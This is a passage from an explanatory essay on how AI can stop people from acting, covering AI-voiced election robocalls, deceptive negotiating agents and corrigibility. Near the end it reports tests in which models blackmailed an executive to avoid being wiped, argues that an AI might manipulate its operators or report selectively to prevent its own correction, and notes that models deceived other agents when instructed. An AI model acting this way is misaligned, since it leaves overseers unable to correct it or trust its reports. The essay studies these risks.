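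Deception helped in 15 of the 18 pairings of models and significantly hurt in none. In separate tests where one agent had to approve another's proposals, deception again had the largest average effect, ahead of persuasion and coercion.

A target that recognizes pressure may still believe false claims, and an assistant arranging a meeting usually cannot check what the other side says about its own user's calendar. The suspicious prospector would ask for evidence or discount any claim that the speaker had an obvious reason to make, but these assistants apparently did so too rarely. The influencers were following instructions, so the results measure how well the models could deceive when told to, not how often they would do it on their own.

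## The risks: misuse, lost autonomy and AI that resists correction

Smith and colleagues could measure the effect of deception because they knew which meeting time each agent wanted and could run the same negotiation without deception. Outside an experiment, successful prevention usually leaves no evidence to count. A forged vote leaves a ballot paper and a fraudulent payment leaves an account entry, but a voter who stays at home because of a false message looks the same as one who stays at home because they are busy.

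### Actions that never happen

The target may never notice the manipulation. If someone falsely tells Harold that the food truck has gone, he eats a sandwich at his desk and nothing happens to make him suspicious. Even if he discovers the lie a week later, he can't be sure it changed what he did, because it rained that day and he might have stayed in anyway. By then it may also be too late to undo the harm. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but someone who was tricked into not voting can't vote after the election.

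Swarup argues that an agent has to monitor its own agency, and that an agent that can't detect attacks on its agency effectively has none. For example, it might keep making new plans while an adversary makes every one of them fail. Such an agent could at least learn from these failures. Interference with a desire or an intention is harder to detect than a blocked action, because a target that never forms the intention makes no plan and so sees no failure.

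Message logs can show who sent what to whom, but not whether the messages changed what anyone did. To measure that, a researcher has to compare people who received a message with similar people who did not. US states record who voted, so a researcher with a list of the people called could make this comparison for an election. Suppose an influencer calls 5,000 voters, chosen at random from a list of 10,000, and half the people on the list would normally vote. Turnout in two groups of this size will often differ by a percentage point or two by chance. The calls would have to keep about 100 people at home before the researcher could distinguish their effect from chance, and the comparison still would not identify those people.

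A company that runs a chatbot is much better placed to measure how many customers the chatbot has stopped from leaving. It has the logs, and it can send different messages to different customers, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they compared manipulative goodbyes with a neutral one. It may therefore be the only party that knows the number.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, investigated, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the operation from emails, texts, call records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it.

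Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance who worked as a street magician made the recording for $150, using voice-cloning software. Kramer then made the calls show the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was leading a campaign to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. A calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

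Kramer directed almost the whole message at the intention. A Democratic voter wants the party to win and normally believes that voting helps. Kramer appealed to that desire by asking for help in electing Democrats in November, but attacked the reason belief. The voice said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans and would make no difference, and that it was important to "save your vote for the November election". The FCC treated this last remark as false information about eligibility, because people can vote in both elections. Kramer did not attack the opportunity, for instance by claiming that the polling stations had closed.

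The cloned voice gave listeners much less reason to doubt the call than Kramer's words alone could have, because Biden appeared to want what they wanted. A stranger who tells Democrats to stay at home gives them reason to ask why, and the FCC remarks that a call in Kramer's own voice and from his own number would have been pointless.

Even so, the call did not convince everyone. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *With a Biden voice deepfake, AI wades into NH voter suppression* (2024), Gail Huntley thought the voice was Biden's but decided the call was a scam because what he was saying made no sense. Three voters who later sued Kramer also saw through it and voted. These four people tell us little about how well the message worked, because anyone who believed it completely would have had no reason to call a journalist or a lawyer.

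Kramer's timing left only a little room for a correction. The former party chair spent that evening and all of the next day telling people the call was fake, and news coverage began on Monday. Since the voters still wanted their party to win, learning the truth by Tuesday was enough to restore their reason to vote.

| Date | Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | FCC settlement with Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | $1 million penalty |
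| September 2024 | FCC order against Kramer | $6 million fine |
| June 2025 | State criminal trial | Not guilty on 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate |
| November 2025 | Federal civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters | $7,500 to each voter and a nationwide ban on similar conduct |

Neither the FCC nor the federal court had to find that the calls had stopped anyone from voting. The FCC fined Kramer for falsifying the caller's number with intent to defraud, which does not require the fraud to succeed. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. In the civil case, the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) notes that the Voting Rights Act forbids even an attempt to intimidate, threaten or coerce someone out of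 voting. The magistrate judge therefore recommended judgment for the three voters, although they had all cast their ballots. Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court took the allegations as true without testing them at trial.

The criminal jury, by contrast, acquitted Kramer, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. Kramer had told the jurors that he made the calls to warn people about AI. He also argued that the voter-suppression law did not apply, because the national party had not approved the primary's date and the vote was only a straw poll. The verdict does not show which argument, if either, persuaded them. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer refuses to pay the voters or the FCC.

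Laws against attempts can thus work even when nobody can measure the effect, but only if investigators find the sender. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false. But phone companies' records let investigators trace the calls from Lingo back to the calling company within about two weeks, and the magician went public later that month. A message sent from an anonymous account abroad might leave no such trail.

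### Later election cases

Generative AI did not overwhelm that year's presidential election. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the technology-policy researcher Daniel Schiff says that no large last-minute campaign changed turnout by giving people false information about where to vote. Smaller cases have continued.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a video imitating a news bulletin from the broadcaster RTÉ falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. RTÉ reports that the video also said the vote had been cancelled. According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), it stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and had nearly 30,000 views. Connolly won, and turnout was 45.8 per cent, 1.9 points higher than in 2018, according to International IDEA, an organisation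 that studies elections. The video may still have kept some voters at home, because turnout might have risen further without it.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, an AI-generated video showed masked police walking round a polling station and looking at how people voted. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to a TikTok account whose owner had labelled it AI-generated. Two days later, someone posted it on X as "Trump's version of Midterm Election 2026". La Prensa's *Es de IA el video de supuestos policías estadounidenses custodiando a votantes* (2026) describes a similar fake, posted on Facebook the day before the vote with a question about whether immigration agents should be at polling places.

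Neither fact-check shows that anyone made these videos to keep people from voting, and the caption on X reads more like a criticism of the president. The video could still frighten voters, but many people were already afraid. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, cites a September poll in which 40 per cent of respondents thought immigration officers were likely to appear at polling places in their area. Officials had said they had no plans to send agents in large numbers, but had not ruled it out in every case. To measure the video's effect, a researcher would have to separate it from the effect of real news, which had also given voters this belief.

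| False claim or scene | Belief that it could remove | Step it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on Tuesday helps the Republicans | Voting serves the voter's aims | Intention |
| Connolly has withdrawn | A vote for her could help her win | Intention |
| The election is off | There is an election to vote in | Action |
| Masked police are watching voters | Voting is safe, or police will not interfere | Intention or action |

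None of these fakes tried to make people stop caring who won. Doing that would probably take many messages over a long period. It would also be harder to debunk than a false announcement, because a gradual loss of interest isn't a claim that a fact-checker can refute.

Election cases become public because journalists and officials look for them. A chatbot that talks a customer out of a complaint or a cancellation does so in private, so a lack of scandals is weak evidence that companies don't use AI this way.

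### Who decides which actions are unwanted?

The same technique can protect people. Suppose a fraudster phones Nora, pretends to be from her bank, and persuades her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She opens the bank's app, where an AI assistant detects that the payment matches a known fraud. It tells her that the bank never asks customers to move money, and that the account belongs to a stranger. She cancels the payment. The assistant has removed a reason belief, but a false one that the fraudster had planted. It also reached her at the only moment a warning could help, when no human adviser was available.

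The objection is that the assistant would work just as well for a worse purpose. The bank, which chooses the payments to discourage, could start with payments to fraudsters and then add payments to rival banks. An employer could have its assistant discourage complaints to a regulator, and a government could have one discourage protests. In the model by Bosse and colleagues, the influencer's reasoning starts from the unwanted action, and no rule checks whether preventing it is legitimate.

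Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of its users, its developers and society. They think its governing principles should come from fair deliberation in society and include laws, norms and ethical standards. On this view, the bank may warn Nora about fraud because she would want the warning and the law protects her from it, but the bank may not discourage her from using a rival, because only the bank would benefit. Their proposal gives less guidance when users and society disagree, as when someone wants to take a legal but dangerous drug, or when the government that makes the laws is itself the influencer.

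Mistakes are hard to correct even when the purpose is good. Suppose the assistant warns 1,000 customers, of whom 100 are dealing with fraudsters, and 80 per cent of each group cancel. The bank has prevented 80 frauds and 720 legitimate payments, but it could easily report all 800 cancellations as frauds prevented. A customer who cancelled the purchase of a car from an honest seller may even thank the bank, and will probably never find out about the mistake.

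The bank could measure the error rate by letting some suspicious payments through without a warning, but some of those customers would lose their savings. Checking afterwards whether the recipients of cancelled payments were genuine would do less harm. The bank can also limit the harm from mistaken warnings by telling customers exactly why it is suspicious and leaving the decision to them. A customer who knows that the seller is her cousin can then ignore the warning, though some customers will find even an accurate warning paternalistic.

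The choice of which actions count as unwanted matters more at scale. Swarup notes that large-scale attacks on people's agency used to be impractical because the attacker needed far more control and computing power than its targets, but generative AI has made it easy to produce customised messages in bulk. If millions of people use the same assistant, one line in its instructions can discourage all of them from the same action, and each will see only their own conversation.

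### Why an AI system might prevent its own correction

In all these cases, a person or an organisation chose the action to prevent. An AI system might also have an action of its own to prevent, namely its correction by the people who run it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it. They argue that most goals would give a capable system a reason to resist, and that manipulating its programmers would be one way to do so. The argument has five premises:

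1. The system has a goal, and chooses actions that advance it.
2. Changing the system or shutting it down would thwart that goal.
3. The system can foresee that its operators might do this.
4. It can make this less likely by shaping what they believe.
5. Nothing else that the system values outweighs the advantage of doing so.

If all five are true, the system will try to shape its operators' beliefs so that they do not correct it. It can arrive at this plan through the same desire refinement as the prey. The system can achieve its goal only if its operators do not shut it down. They will shut it down only if they intend to, and they will intend to only if they believe something is wrong with it, so the system desires that they not believe this. The system does not have to fear death to form this desire, because a shutdown matters to it only as something that would block its goal.

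Critics of premise 1 can say that a language model carries no single goal from one conversation to the next. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot answering separate questions will scheme to stay switched on. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a system working on one task for days will do so, because the argument requires a goal only for as long as the task lasts.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the system's goal. A system that has to finish a report by Friday loses nothing if its operators shut it down on Saturday. Designers might try to build acceptance of shutdown into the goal, but Soares and colleagues show why this is difficult. Suppose a system scores 10 if it carries on working and 4 if it shuts down properly after someone presses a button. It gains 6 points by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 12, it gains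 2 points by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

Setting both scores at 10, an approach called utility indifference, removes the two incentives. But a system that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it if it breaks, or to ensure that any new system it builds will obey the button. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

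Premise 3 is easy to satisfy if the system reads its operators' email. Like the persuaders in the "revealed" version of MindGames, it then does not have to ask what its targets believe. A system that sees only its own task may have no information about its operators' plans.

Premise 4 is weaker when operators are suspicious. A system that aims to keep running will say it is safe whether or not it is, so its assurances are not evidence of safety. Operators who rely on their own tests and records have little reason to believe them. The premise is stronger for operators who have no time to check the system's work and rely on its reports, since they are much closer to naive targets.

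*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) challenges premise 5. In its model, a robot wants what is good for its operator but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the operator decide. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the operator and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the operator allows the action only when it is good.

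This robot has a reason not to manipulate its operator. If it talked the operator into approving everything, the value of waiting would fall from 6 to 2, because the operator's decision would no longer tell it anything. But the result changes if the operator makes mistakes. Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice |
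|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | Act |
| 99% | 9.8 | 7.9 | Act |

In this example, the robot waits only if it thinks the operator is more likely to be right than it is. An overconfident robot will therefore ignore the operator just when it most needs correcting. The model also assumes that the robot cares about the operator's interests. A system with some other fixed goal gains nothing from learning what the operator wants.

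### Models that threatened an executive

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would act against people about to replace them. In the best-known scenario, a model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. The model learned from the emails that an executive was about to have the model wiped and was having an affair. Many models, from several developers, threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

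The threat follows the pattern of anticipatory manipulation. The model inferred what Kyle wanted to keep secret and made him believe that wiping the model would expose him. This is coercion, because it works only if he knows he is being pressured.

The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers gave the model its goal, and the emails contained both news of the wipe and the means of preventing it, so the scenario assumed the first four premises. It tested only whether the model's other values would stop it from acting. Milder options also looked useless, because a colleague had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. It misbehaved more often when the assistant had a name other than Claude. The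 results therefore show that the models could choose coercion when the scenario strongly favoured it, but not how often a system working in a real company would do so.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, which did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools such as email. They then tried several kinds of training to change the behaviour in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and tested how often it would resort to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

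| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI that resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The advice conversations achieved this with one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples, although they never showed an AI facing a temptation itself. They also produced the best behaviour on a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

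Developers can therefore change Premise 5. In one answer, for example, the trained model considered blackmail, telling the company's leaders about the affair, raising concerns about the rushed timetable, and arguing its case, then decided to comply because the company had the right to replace it. An untrained model had called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and gone ahead with it because its main instruction was to serve American interests. These explanations may not reveal what produced the decisions, but the models still behaved differently.

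Blackmail is easy to count because the threat is in the email. If the model had instead raised only its true concerns about the timetable, it might have delayed the wipe without anyone recognising the attempt. Operators may well want to hear such concerns, but a system that reports only those that favour its own survival is doing what the farmer did with his boreholes. A low rate of blackmail is not evidence that a model will avoid this kind of selective reporting.

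### Safeguards and their gaps

Developers can limit how a model may influence people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have. It directs Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the document treats that as a warning sign. It also gives high priority to not undermining human oversight. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis.

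Both documents therefore cover selective disclosure as well as lies. But every answer leaves something out, and a reader who sees only the answer can't always tell whether the model omitted a fact to be brief or to sway the reader. The rules also apply only to the models that these companies train to follow them, and Kramer needed only software that could read his script in Biden's voice.

Disclosure to the target helps people discount a message, as the prospector does once she knows how the farmer chooses what to show her. For this to work, the disclosure has to reveal the sender's aim. An "AI-generated" label alone reveals neither the aim nor what the sender left out. People can also lose the label when they copy a video to another platform. New Hampshire law already required prerecorded political calls to identify who was behind them, and Kramer ignored it. Disclosure rules therefore work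 better on identifiable companies than on those who most want to deceive.

Developers can also try to remove the incentive during training. Utility indifference is an attempt to do this for shutdown, and the advice conversations give a model competing reasons to accept correction. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. A company that rewards its chatbot for every customer who stays will push it towards the companion apps' tactics. Training also doesn't change the incentives of the people who use the model. An operator who profits from fewer complaints can still instruct it to discourage them.

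Testing before release can reveal prevention that would otherwise be invisible, because the testers decide what a simulated customer intends to do. If the customer sets out to cancel a contract but keeps it, the testers know that something in the conversation stopped the cancellation. They can repeat the test with different operator instructions and read the messages to see whether the chatbot used evidence or pressure.

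A good score may reflect familiarity with the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Although Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail test and its companion tests, Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Gabriel and colleagues say that most evaluations examine the model alone and pay too little attention to how it affects its users and society. A simulated customer has only the beliefs and desires that the testers thought to give it. Finding out what a chatbot does to real customers would require comparing their decisions after release, using logs that usually belong to the company that a bad result would harm most.
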